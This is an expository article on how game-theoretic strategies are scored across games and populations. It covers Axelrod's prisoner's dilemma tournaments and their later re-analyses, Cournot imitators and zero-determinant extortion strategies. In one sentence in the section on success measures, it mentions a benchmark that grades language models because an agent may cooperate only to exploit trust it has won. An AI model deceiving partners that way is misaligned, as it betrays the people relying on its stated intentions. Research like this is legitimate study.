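# Evaluating strategies in mixed populations and across many kinds of games

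## What must be fixed before a strategy can be scored?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as on their own. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use it, and most of them eventually want to know which strategy, or way of playing, is best. The answer usually depends on who else is playing. Driving on the left works in Britain and fails in France because other drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. When the same people meet in many kinds of situation, the answer also depends on which kinds, since a habit that helps in one can hurt in another. Anyone who wants to score a strategy therefore has to specify the other players and the situations first, and different choices can change which strategy scores highest.

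### Games, strategies and decision rules

In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth define a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player, and it may stand for money, offspring or satisfaction. An action is a choice at one point in the game. A strategy is a plan that gives an action for every situation that can arise in the game (AI researchers call it a policy). When the players move only once, and at the same time, a strategy is just an action, and many authors use the words interchangeably. But when the same two players repeat a game with two actions each, Szabó and Fáth's formula gives 16 strategies that respond only to the previous round and 65,536 that respond to the previous two.

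A decision rule is more general than a strategy because it returns a choice for any game, including one the player has never met. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, call this a choice principle and treat it as a mapping from every game in some class to a subset of that game's actions. For example, "cooperate" is an action, "cooperate until the other player defects" is a strategy for a repeated game, and "choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad" is a decision rule called maximin.

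### Two basic games

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The story of prisoners in separate cells, each deciding whether to confess, came from the mathematician Albert Tucker. In the version used here, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Yet both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

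Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, in which they choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

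The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. Suppose that a successful stag hunt gives each hunter 6, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare gives 2 whatever the other does. There are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both players do better in the first. The right choice depends on how likely the other hunter is to join the stag hunt. With these numbers, stag has the higher expected payoff when that chance is above one third. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the payoffs at 4, 0 and 3 instead, so a hunter needs to be more than three quarters sure. Skyrms argues that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but need some trust in each other. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who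 is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

Neither of these is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that one player can secure against any opponent and that the other can prevent that player from exceeding. A strategy can therefore be judged by what it guarantees, without asking who the opponents are, but only if a guarantee is what one wants. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random in equal shares will average zero against any opponent, even a crowd that always plays rock, whereas someone who plays paper against that crowd will win every time. The guarantee is even less useful as a guide outside zero-sum games. Maximin, the rule of choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, selects hare in every stag hunt,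 although the other hunter has no reason to wish the player harm.

### Which types spread

Evolutionary game theorists drop the assumption of rational players and study a population in which the types that earn more become more common. The population mix is the share of players who follow each strategy or decision rule. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the main stability concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, into wide use in 1973. Write u(a,b) for the payoff to type a when it meets type b. Type a is evolutionarily stable if, for every other type b, either u(a,a) is greater than u(b,a), or the two are equal and u(a,b) is greater than u(b,b). This means that a small group of newcomers either does worse against residents than the residents do, or ties on that measure and does worse against newcomers than the residents do. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium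 strategy, but some Nash equilibrium strategies are not evolutionarily stable.

Stability is a static test. For the process of change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from the assumption that a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If the steps are small this becomes the replicator dynamics:

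dx(i)/dt = x(i) · [f(i) − f̄] / f̄

Here x(i) is the share of type i, f(i) is its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff over everyone. Many authors leave out the final division, which affects only the speed. Types that earn more than average grow, and those that earn less shrink. In the prisoner's dilemma, this drives cooperators towards extinction whenever any defectors are present. In the stag hunt above, stag hunters take over if they start as more than a third of the population and disappear if they start as less. This is why Skyrms finds that a population of hare hunters cannot switch to hunting stag through this process.

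Growth is an imperfect measure of a strategy's merit. The encyclopedia entry warns that a type may earn more than average only because of the current mix of the population, and that this advantage can vanish once many players have copied it. The equation also cannot introduce a type that nobody is using yet, however well it would do.

### The basic score, with an example

To score a decision rule across several games, one needs a game distribution, which fixes how often each kind of game comes up. The basic score is then an average taken twice:

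V(r) = Σ_G μ(G) Σ_s x(s) u_G(r,s)

For a single game G, the inner sum averages the payoff u_G(r,s) that rule r earns against each opposing rule s, weighted by the share x(s) of the population that uses s. The outer sum averages these results over games, weighted by each game's frequency μ(G).

Two rules can be compared in the two games above, assuming the games are equally common. The trusting rule always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and always hunts stag. The cautious rule always defects and always hunts hare, as maximin prescribes in both games.

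| Population | Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters trusting | Trusting | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Three quarters trusting | Cautious | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| One quarter trusting | Trusting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One quarter trusting | Cautious | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

Both halves of the table use the same rules and games, but the order reverses. If we apply the generational rule behind the replicator dynamics to these scores, a trusting share of 75% rises to 80% in one generation, while a share of 25% falls to 16%. The trusting share grows when it starts above one half and shrinks when it starts below.

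Averaging the games before looking at the population shows why. This gives what Galeazzi and Franke call a meta-game, a single table of each rule's average payoff against itself and the other rules. Here the trusting rule earns 4 against itself and 0 against the cautious rule, while the cautious rule earns 2.5 against the trusting rule and 1.5 against itself. This is another stag hunt, and each rule is evolutionarily stable once it is common.

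The game weights matter just as much. If the population stays three quarters trusting and m is the prisoner's dilemma's share of play, the trusting rule's overall lead is 2.5 − 3.5m, because it trails the cautious rule by 1 point in that game and leads by 2.5 in the stag hunt. It falls behind once m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Above 80%, it would trail even if every opponent were trusting, because the averaged table is then a prisoner's dilemma. If fewer than a third of the players are trusting, no choice of weights puts the trusting rule ahead.

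The score also compares only the rules that somebody has entered. In the mostly trusting population, a player who defected in the prisoner's dilemma but hunted stag would earn 3.5, more than either entered rule. The trusting rule's 3.0 therefore makes it the better of the two rules entered, but not the best possible rule.

### Where the weights and the payoffs come from

The weights μ can come from outside circumstances, from the procedure that generates the games, or from the evaluator. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, let outside circumstances determine them. Their motivating example is a corn market in which buyers have the upper hand after the harvest and sellers have it in winter. Galeazzi and Franke draw payoffs at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10, and they note that their simulated averages depend on how often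 this procedure produces each type of game. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, which is about testing AI agents, leave the weights to the evaluator and count this as an advantage. It is one if the evaluator has a definite use in mind. Otherwise equal weights are the natural default, but they are still a choice, and they depend on how finely the evaluator divides the games into kinds. For example, splitting the stag hunt into a summer and a winter version would double its weight relative to each of the other games.

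The population term uses the same x(s) in every game and for every player, which implicitly assumes that everyone meets opponents at random and that the mix of opponents is the same in each game. Pi and colleagues instead study a network in which each player meets only k neighbours. Assuming that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, they derive a condition for cooperation to have the better chance of taking over a large population. If the two games here are equally common and use their payoff scale, the condition holds when each player has three neighbours but fails with four.

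Scale is probably the least secure part of the formula. Adding payoffs from different games makes sense only if a point in one game is worth the same as a point in another. Within a single game the size of the unit hardly matters, since, as Szabó and Fáth point out, multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change the Nash equilibria. In V(r), however, tripling the payoffs of one game has the same effect on the ranking as tripling its weight. This may not be a problem if the payoffs are all in dollars or all in offspring. But if they represent satisfaction, someone has to derive the numbers from people's preferences, which *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) describes as delicate and slow.

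One remedy is to put every game on a standard scale. Pi and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0 in each game. On this scale, with equal weights and three quarters of the population trusting as before, the trusting rule in the example scores about 0.56 and the cautious rule 0.75. The cautious rule now leads, even though neither rule plays any differently. Lanctot and colleagues instead avoid the problem by treating each game as a voter that only ranks the contestants. The cautious rule ranks first in the prisoner's dilemma and the trusting rule ranks first in the stag hunt, so they tie. Rankings need no common unit, but they discard the fact that one margin was two and a half times the other, which is a real loss if that difference was meaningful.

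### Success, and the thing being judged

Every score thus depends on three choices: the opponents and games that count, the measure of success, and the unit under judgment. The formula measures success by average payoff, but other measures are reasonable. In the example, the trusting rule draws with other trusting players and loses to cautious ones in both games, whatever the population mix or the weighting of the games. Counting wins would therefore never favour it, even where it earns 3.0 to the cautious rule's 2.25. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) gives a reason to take relative payoff seriously, which is that evolution may favour it over absolute payoff in small populations. Others doubt that either kind of payoff is enough. In *M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 games for language models, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) also grade the models' reasoning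 and messages, because an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the trust it has won.

One can judge an action, a strategy or a decision rule, and the verdicts can differ. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better action against any opponent. Now consider a series in which each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and two strategies for playing it. One always defects. The other, which Skyrms calls Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. Two Trigger players can expect totals of 5 each. A constant defector gets 4.5 against Trigger and 2.5 against another constant defector, and Trigger gets 1.5 against a constant defector. This is a stag hunt again, so the better strategy depends on the opponent, unlike the better action in a single round. (Skyrms uses payoffs one point higher and reaches the same conclusion.)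 Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma scored strategies for a whole series in this way.

A decision rule applies to an even wider range of situations. The trusting rule gives up a point in every prisoner's dilemma it plays, and it can come out ahead only because its total includes the stag hunts. Philosophers have argued over whether a good total can justify a choice that was worse in the individual case, most persistently in connection with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice.

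## How far does a strategy's rank depend on the other players?

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. He could not calculate the answer because, as he explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), no strategy is best against every opponent when later moves matter enough. The best reply to a constant defector is to defect from the start, while the best reply to Trigger, which always defects once its opponent has defected, is never to defect. A player has to make the first move without knowing which of these the opponent is using. So Axelrod invited people to submit strategies as computer programs and had the programs play each other.

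### Axelrod's two tournaments

Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. On each move, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average total score per match. A program scored 600 in a match if both players always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

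Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move, won with a score of 504. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the simplest program in the tournament. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few moves. The top eight programs were all nice and scored between 472 and 504, while the best of the others scored 401.

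Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their ranking among themselves depended on how they did against the other programs, mainly two that Axelrod calls kingmakers. One of these, Downing, estimated how often its opponent cooperated after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move it expected to earn more in the long run. It initially assumed that its opponent did not respond to its moves, so it opened with two defections. Tit for tat punished these and resumed cooperating as soon as Downing did, which corrected Downing's estimates and earned tit for tat 597 points. Friedman, which was Trigger under its author's name, never cooperated again after the first defection and earned 207.

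Axelrod sent his analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, and received 62 programs from six countries. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, and the average was 151 moves. Tit for tat won again, which is better evidence than its first win because the entrants knew what they had to beat. Tit for two tats is more lenient and defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod calculated that it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Some of the new programs tested their opponents for this leniency and exploited it.

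Axelrod knew that a different mix of entrants might have produced a different winner, so he tested how much the result depended on the mix. He found that a program's scores against five of the entries predicted its overall score almost perfectly, which meant those five could represent most of the field. He then calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments. Each multiplied by five the weight of either one of the representatives or the part of the overall score that those five did not account for. Tit for tat won five of the six and came second in the other.

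The other check was an "ecological" rerun, in which the programs' shares of the population changed much as under the replicator dynamics. Programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost vanished after 50 generations. Harrington, which had come eighth and was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for a while by exploiting weak opponents, then declined as they died out. Tit for tat kept its lead throughout and was still growing faster than any other program after 1,000 generations.

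These are good checks against an unlucky mix of the existing entries, but they cannot show what would have happened against strategies that nobody submitted.

### How much the field decided

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every pairing in the first tournament, so readers can recalculate the ranking with an entrant removed. Without Downing, Nydegger rises from third to first, averaging 509 points to tit for tat's 498. Without Graaskamp, the other kingmaker, as well, tit for tat averages 490 and falls to eighth of thirteen, behind all seven of the other nice programs, which score between 504 and 515. Tit for tat's weakness was against the random program, from which it earned 441 points while Friedman earned 598. Because tit for tat copies the other player's last move, it cooperated about half the time with a program whose moves didn't depend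 on its own.

Rapoport and colleagues kept all the entrants and changed the format. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. An entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30% and one by Stein and Rapoport 25%.

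The finals were mostly between nice programs, and the pairwise scores suggest why tit for tat lost them. When it met either of those two programs, it got 595 and the other got 600, which is what happens if the opponent cooperates for 198 moves and defects on the last two. The margin is tiny, and the trick works only when players know how long the match is. The 11% therefore shows that tit for tat's first place came from matches against the weaker programs, which a final leaves out, and not that it was a poor strategy. When Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the entries by matches won, tit for tat came last, because a player who only copies can never finish a match ahead.

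Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also re-examined the second tournament, in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They got the surviving program code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but far from certain. The average cooperation rate was high, at 75%. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with tit for tat.

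The same researchers then added newcomers from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of more than 200 strategies that Vincent Knight started in 2015. They tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of 209 strategies to the original 63, almost 79 million line-ups in all. Tit for tat won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on the number of newcomers. Knight's blog post of the same title (2025) argues that the original field happened to suit tit for tat and that generalising from it is a mistake. The results support this reading over robustness, because even with four newcomers the original strategies made up 94% of the field. When all 209 joined at once, the highest-ranked original entry was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

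In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament among 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. Researchers had used computers to train most of the strategies that ranked above it, adjusting them over many trials to score well against others in the same library.

### Mistakes and short matches

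All these tournaments assumed that players carry out the moves they intend. Game theorists use the word noise for a small chance that an action comes out as its opposite, and tit for tat copes badly with it. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit for tat, and Ann defects by mistake on move 3:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cooperates | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
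| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Points (Ann, Ben) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

Ben copies Ann's defection on move 4 while Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it is as likely to make things worse as better. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. But if the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation.

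When mistakes are rare and the match is very long, the pair spends a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points a move, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer only delays the fall to this average. With a 1% chance of error for each player on each move, a match of 151 moves will contain about three mistakes.

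Something similar happened in Axelrod's first tournament, even without noise. Joss played like tit for tat but defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, two of these unprovoked defections led both programs to defect on every move from move 26 to the end, and they finished with 241 and 236 points.

The remedy is to let some defections pass. If Ben had been playing tit for two tats, he would have lost 3 points on the move where Ann made her mistake, and the two would have kept cooperating. But the newer programs exploited this leniency in the second tournament, so the best amount of it depends on the opponents as well as the error rate. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1% noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of tit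 for tat. They point out that the test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who would probably have written different programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

Match length matters because retaliation takes time to outweigh the gain from defecting. Let p be the chance that the match ends after any given move, so the average match has 1/p moves. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3/p points. A player who always defects gets 5 on the first move and 1 on each later move, for an expected total of 4 + 1/p. Cooperating is better if p is below one half. At p = 0.1, cooperating earns an average of 30 points and defecting earns 14.

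In mixed fields, however, defectors take over much sooner. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that they dominated once p reached about 0.1. This is probably because mixed fields also contain strategies that respond weakly or not at all to the opponent's moves, and defection scores better than cooperation against those strategies however long the match lasts.

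### Thousands of random line-ups

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the widest test of how ranks change with conditions. The study ran 11,400 trials using 195 strategies from the library. Each trial used a random number of strategies, from 3 to 195, and a random match length of up to 200 moves. The selected strategies played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches could end after any move, and one with both complications. This gave 45,600 tournaments in total. For the main results, the study kept noisy tournaments only if the error rate was at most 10%, and applied the same limit to the chance of a match ending after each move. This left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with uncertain endings and 117 with both.

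The study measures a strategy's success by its median rank over all the tournaments it entered, on a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last. In the earlier version of the study, tit for tat had a median of 0.34 in the standard tournaments. This is above the middle but well behind the trained strategies at the top, which had medians of around 0.01.

A different strategy led each of the four tournament types. DBS, which was designed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, had a median rank of 0 (first place) in noisy tournaments, so it won at least half of those it entered. It was 13th in standard tournaments.

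Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments: don't be envious of the other player's score, don't be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues keep the advice to reciprocate, but recommend quicker retaliation in short matches and more generosity under noise. They would keep the advice against defecting first only for long matches or ones without noise. They reject the other two pieces of advice. Complicated strategies did well, and so did mildly envious ones, probably because they exploited weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Fully extortionate strategies, which try to outscore every opponent, did not do well.

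Their last recommendation is to adapt to the other entrants. In most types of tournament, the winner tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant. Tit for tat gets close to this rate automatically by copying its opponents, which may explain its early success. The finding is less helpful as advice, because a strategy that aims for the average has to find out what the average is.

More cooperative strategies ranked better in standard tournaments and worse in noisy ones, with correlations of about 0.3 in each direction, so the value of cooperating depends on the conditions. The case for generosity is weaker. Winners often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had betrayed them, but across all strategies, those that cooperated more after a betrayal tended to rank worse in every type of tournament. Once the researchers had controlled for other traits, this penalty was smallest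 under noise.

### Why no strategy can win everywhere

Axelrod's argument about constant defectors and Trigger shows that no strategy can come first in every field, but the loss it establishes is small. Tit for tat does as well as possible against Trigger and scores only one point below the best possible against a constant defector. The case is much stronger with two groups that each cooperate only with their own kind.

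Suppose that members of clique A recognise each other by cooperating on the first move, and members of clique B by defecting on it. After that, a member of either clique cooperates for as long as the other player has given the right signal and has cooperated since. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. (A signal of one move also admits strangers who happen to make the same move. A longer signal would keep most of them out without changing the argument.) A newcomer now joins a field made up entirely of A or entirely of B, without knowing which. If matches last 200 moves and the players cannot foresee the end, the most it can earn from each opponent is:

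| Newcomer's first move | Everyone else in clique A | Everyone else in clique B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 600 | 199 |
| Defect | 204 | 598 |

The best first move in one field loses about two thirds of the available points in the other. Better play later in the match doesn't help, because the opponent has already stopped cooperating for good. Choosing the first move by coin toss averages about 400 points in either field, well short of the best score. Neither clique's strategy is better in itself, because in a population that contains both, whichever clique has a little more than half the members will score more and grow.

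Such cliques have appeared in practice. Glynatsi and Knight describe a 2004 tournament in which a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise each other, so that some could score highly at the expense of the rest. Three of them took the top places. Ranking methods can try to correct for entrants like these. Recognition signals can also arise without anyone planning them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies to survive in a changing population, and some developed an opening "handshake". The strategies best at keeping invaders out relied on handshakes.

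The argument rules out a strategy that is best in every field without information about which field it is in. A player who could watch a few matches first would know how to open. Most tournaments forbid this, but it is often possible outside them. The argument still allows for a strategy that is seldom the best but nearly always good. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, no single strategy did well in all their variations. One exception, a machine with 16 internal states trained with 5% noise, ranked fourth, second, second and fourth in the four types of tournament.

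It is harder to say how far that record would carry over to other opponents. A claim that a strategy does well in most line-ups needs weights for the line-ups, just as a score across several games needs weights for the games. Here the weights came from drawing line-ups at random from a single library of 195 strategies. The average line-up held about 99 of them, so two line-ups of that size would have about half their members in common. The 16-state machine had also been trained against opponents from the same library.

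## Does success mean earning much, earning more than others, or spreading?

Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments on average points, yet it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Success can be measured by average payoff, by payoff relative to the players one meets, by long-run growth in a player's wealth or a type's share of the population, or by how evenly the players divide what they earn. These four measures often lead to the same judgment of how someone played, but they can also lead to different ones.

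### One market, four measures

Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce without knowing the other's choice. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is total output (or zero if Q exceeds 12). Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. If the rival produces q, the most profitable output is (12 − q)/2. Two firms that follow this formula (optimizers) settle at 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one firm instead always produces 9, an optimizer facing it produces 1.5, and the price falls to 1.5.

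| Outputs | Price | Profits | First firm's lead | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 | 32 |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 and 2.25 | 11.25 | 15.75 |

The firm that fixes its output at 9 earns six times as much as its rival, but less than the 16 it would have earned as an optimizer. A firm that fixes its output at 6 earns 18, the same as in a cartel that holds both firms' outputs at 3. But in the cartel its rival also earns 18, so only a measure that includes the rival's profit can distinguish the two cases.

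Whether the firm fixed at 9 spreads depends on whom it competes with for growth. If the two firms are the whole population and grow in proportion to profit, the fixed firm will have six sevenths of the total after one period. If instead a large population pairs off at random in many separate markets, an optimizer earns more than a fixed firm against either type. Against an optimizer, it earns 16 rather than 13.5. Against a fixed firm, it earns 2.25 rather than 0, because two firms fixed at 9 drive the price to zero. Under the replicator dynamics, the fixed firms therefore die out from any starting mix, although they earn more than the optimizer in every market where the two types meet.

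Firms fixed at 6 spread among optimizers because they earn 18 against an optimizer, while optimizers earn 16 against each other. They stop spreading at two elevenths of the population, because two of them in the same market earn nothing. Both types then average about 14.7, less than the 16 that optimizers earned before the invasion. A type can also have more offspring than before and still lose share, if the others gain more. A three-player puzzle in the dispute over decision theories depends on this difference between share and absolute numbers.

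### Imitators against optimizers

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit maximizers because competition eliminates the rest. In *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, Schipper (2005) tried to prove this for a Cournot market with any number of firms but reached the opposite conclusion. Optimizers in the model choose the best reply to the other firms' last outputs, while imitators copy the output of whichever firm made the highest profit in the last round. Every firm occasionally picks an output at random, by mistake or as an experiment.

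An imitator that happens to choose a large output tends to keep it. The optimizers' best reply is to produce less, and the imitator then sees no firm doing better than itself. The market can rest with the imitator producing 9 and the optimizer 1.5. It can also rest with both producing 4, but a single mistake can move it away from that point. Schipper proves, under fairly standard assumptions about demand and costs, that imitators are strictly better off than optimizers in the long run, and infers that imitators would drive optimizers out.

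An optimizer could copy the imitators, but in the example, matching an output of 9 would cut its profit from 2.25 to zero. It stays behind because it won't hurt itself to hurt its rival more. If every firm imitates, the market ends up at the competitive outcome, where price equals the cost of one more unit. Firms that all use the winning rule therefore earn less than a market of optimizers would. Schipper expects the imitators' advantage to weaken if they can remember more than one round, because they might then notice that their own profits had fallen.

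"Better off" here means better off than the other firms in the same market, so the inference about survival holds only if selection acts on that comparison. The many-markets calculation above shows that selection can favor the firm that is worse off by this measure. Blume and Easley found support for Friedman's claim, under reasonable conditions, in an economy where firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. The difference is probably due to market power. A firm too small to move the price can't lower other firms' profits, so raising its own profit is the same as increasing its lead over them.

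In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) asked how badly an imitator can lose. The question followed an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against various learning programs and on average beat all of them except the imitator. The paper's imitator switches to its opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. They matched it with the toughest possible opponent, one that knows exactly what the imitator will do and aims only to maximize its total payoff lead over the imitator.

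In a symmetric game with two actions, this opponent can get ahead only once. If action x earns more than action y when the two meet, the imitator switches to x after the first loss. To get ahead again, the opponent would need y to beat x, which is impossible. With more actions, the opponent can win without limit if and only if some set of actions works like rock, paper and scissors, with each action beaten by another in the set.

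Cournot duopolies with linear demand contain no such cycle. If the imitator starts at 4 in the example, the opponent's best plan is to produce 6, which earns 12 against the imitator's 8. The imitator then moves to 6 as well, and the opponent cannot out-earn it in any later round. The price is now zero, and it stays there if the opponent refuses to fall behind. In that case the opponent wins the match by 4 points in total, but each firm gives up 16 a round indefinitely, so a strategy that is almost impossible to beat can still end up earning nothing.

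### Strategies that never trail

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can go further and dictate how the two scores are related. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. With Axelrod's payoffs, mutual defection earns each player 1 point a move, so let a player's surplus be whatever they average above 1. An extortionate strategy with a factor of 3 enforces

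own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

in a long match, whatever the opponent does. It needs to remember only the last move:

| Last move | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own minus 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
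| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof without determinants. The extortioner's last move counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. In every row, its chance of cooperating next equals that number plus 1/26 of the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance falls by 4/26, from 1 to 11/13. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. So the fourth column must also average zero, which is the equation.

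The extortioner therefore never averages less than its opponent. The equation gives the two players' average surpluses the same sign, and they cannot both be negative because the surpluses on any move add up to 4, 3 or 0. So both players average at least 1, and the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other's. An opponent scores highest by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 a move and gives the extortioner 3.73. Tit for tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1, and so enforces equal scores.

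Press and Dyson concluded that such a player has the advantage over any opponent that only adapts to raise its own score. But they considered one extortioner facing one opponent, and a strategy that spreads also has to play against copies of itself. If two extortioners each demand three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, and each earns 1 point a move, as constant defectors would.

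Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a related strategy that fixes the opponent's average at 2 points. They set it against Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise:

| Average payoff to | Against the zero-determinant strategy | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
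| Zero-determinant strategy | 2 | 2.455 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

Pavlov loses every match against the zero-determinant strategy. But Pavlov earns as much against the zero-determinant strategy as that strategy earns against itself, and it earns more than that strategy does when the opponent is Pavlov. Pavlov's share of the population therefore grows from any starting mix. Adami and Hintze found the same in simulations with 1,024 players.

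Population size matters because in a small group, lowering a rival's payoff helps a player nearly as much as raising its own. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations of roughly ten players or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners could still help cooperation spread. They do no worse than constant defectors when the two types meet, so they can drift into a population of defectors. This allows Pavlov to spread and replace the extortioners.

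Extortion did much better between two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, where extortioners never meet their own kind. The population that evolved more slowly came to extort the faster one, and in one simulation the hosts ended up with over 90% of the surplus.

*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that the zero-determinant strategies that succeed in large single populations are the generous ones. A generous player's score falls short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by a fixed multiple of its opponent's shortfall. It can never outscore its opponent, for the same reason that an extortioner can never score less than its opponent. But two generous players earn the full 3 points each.

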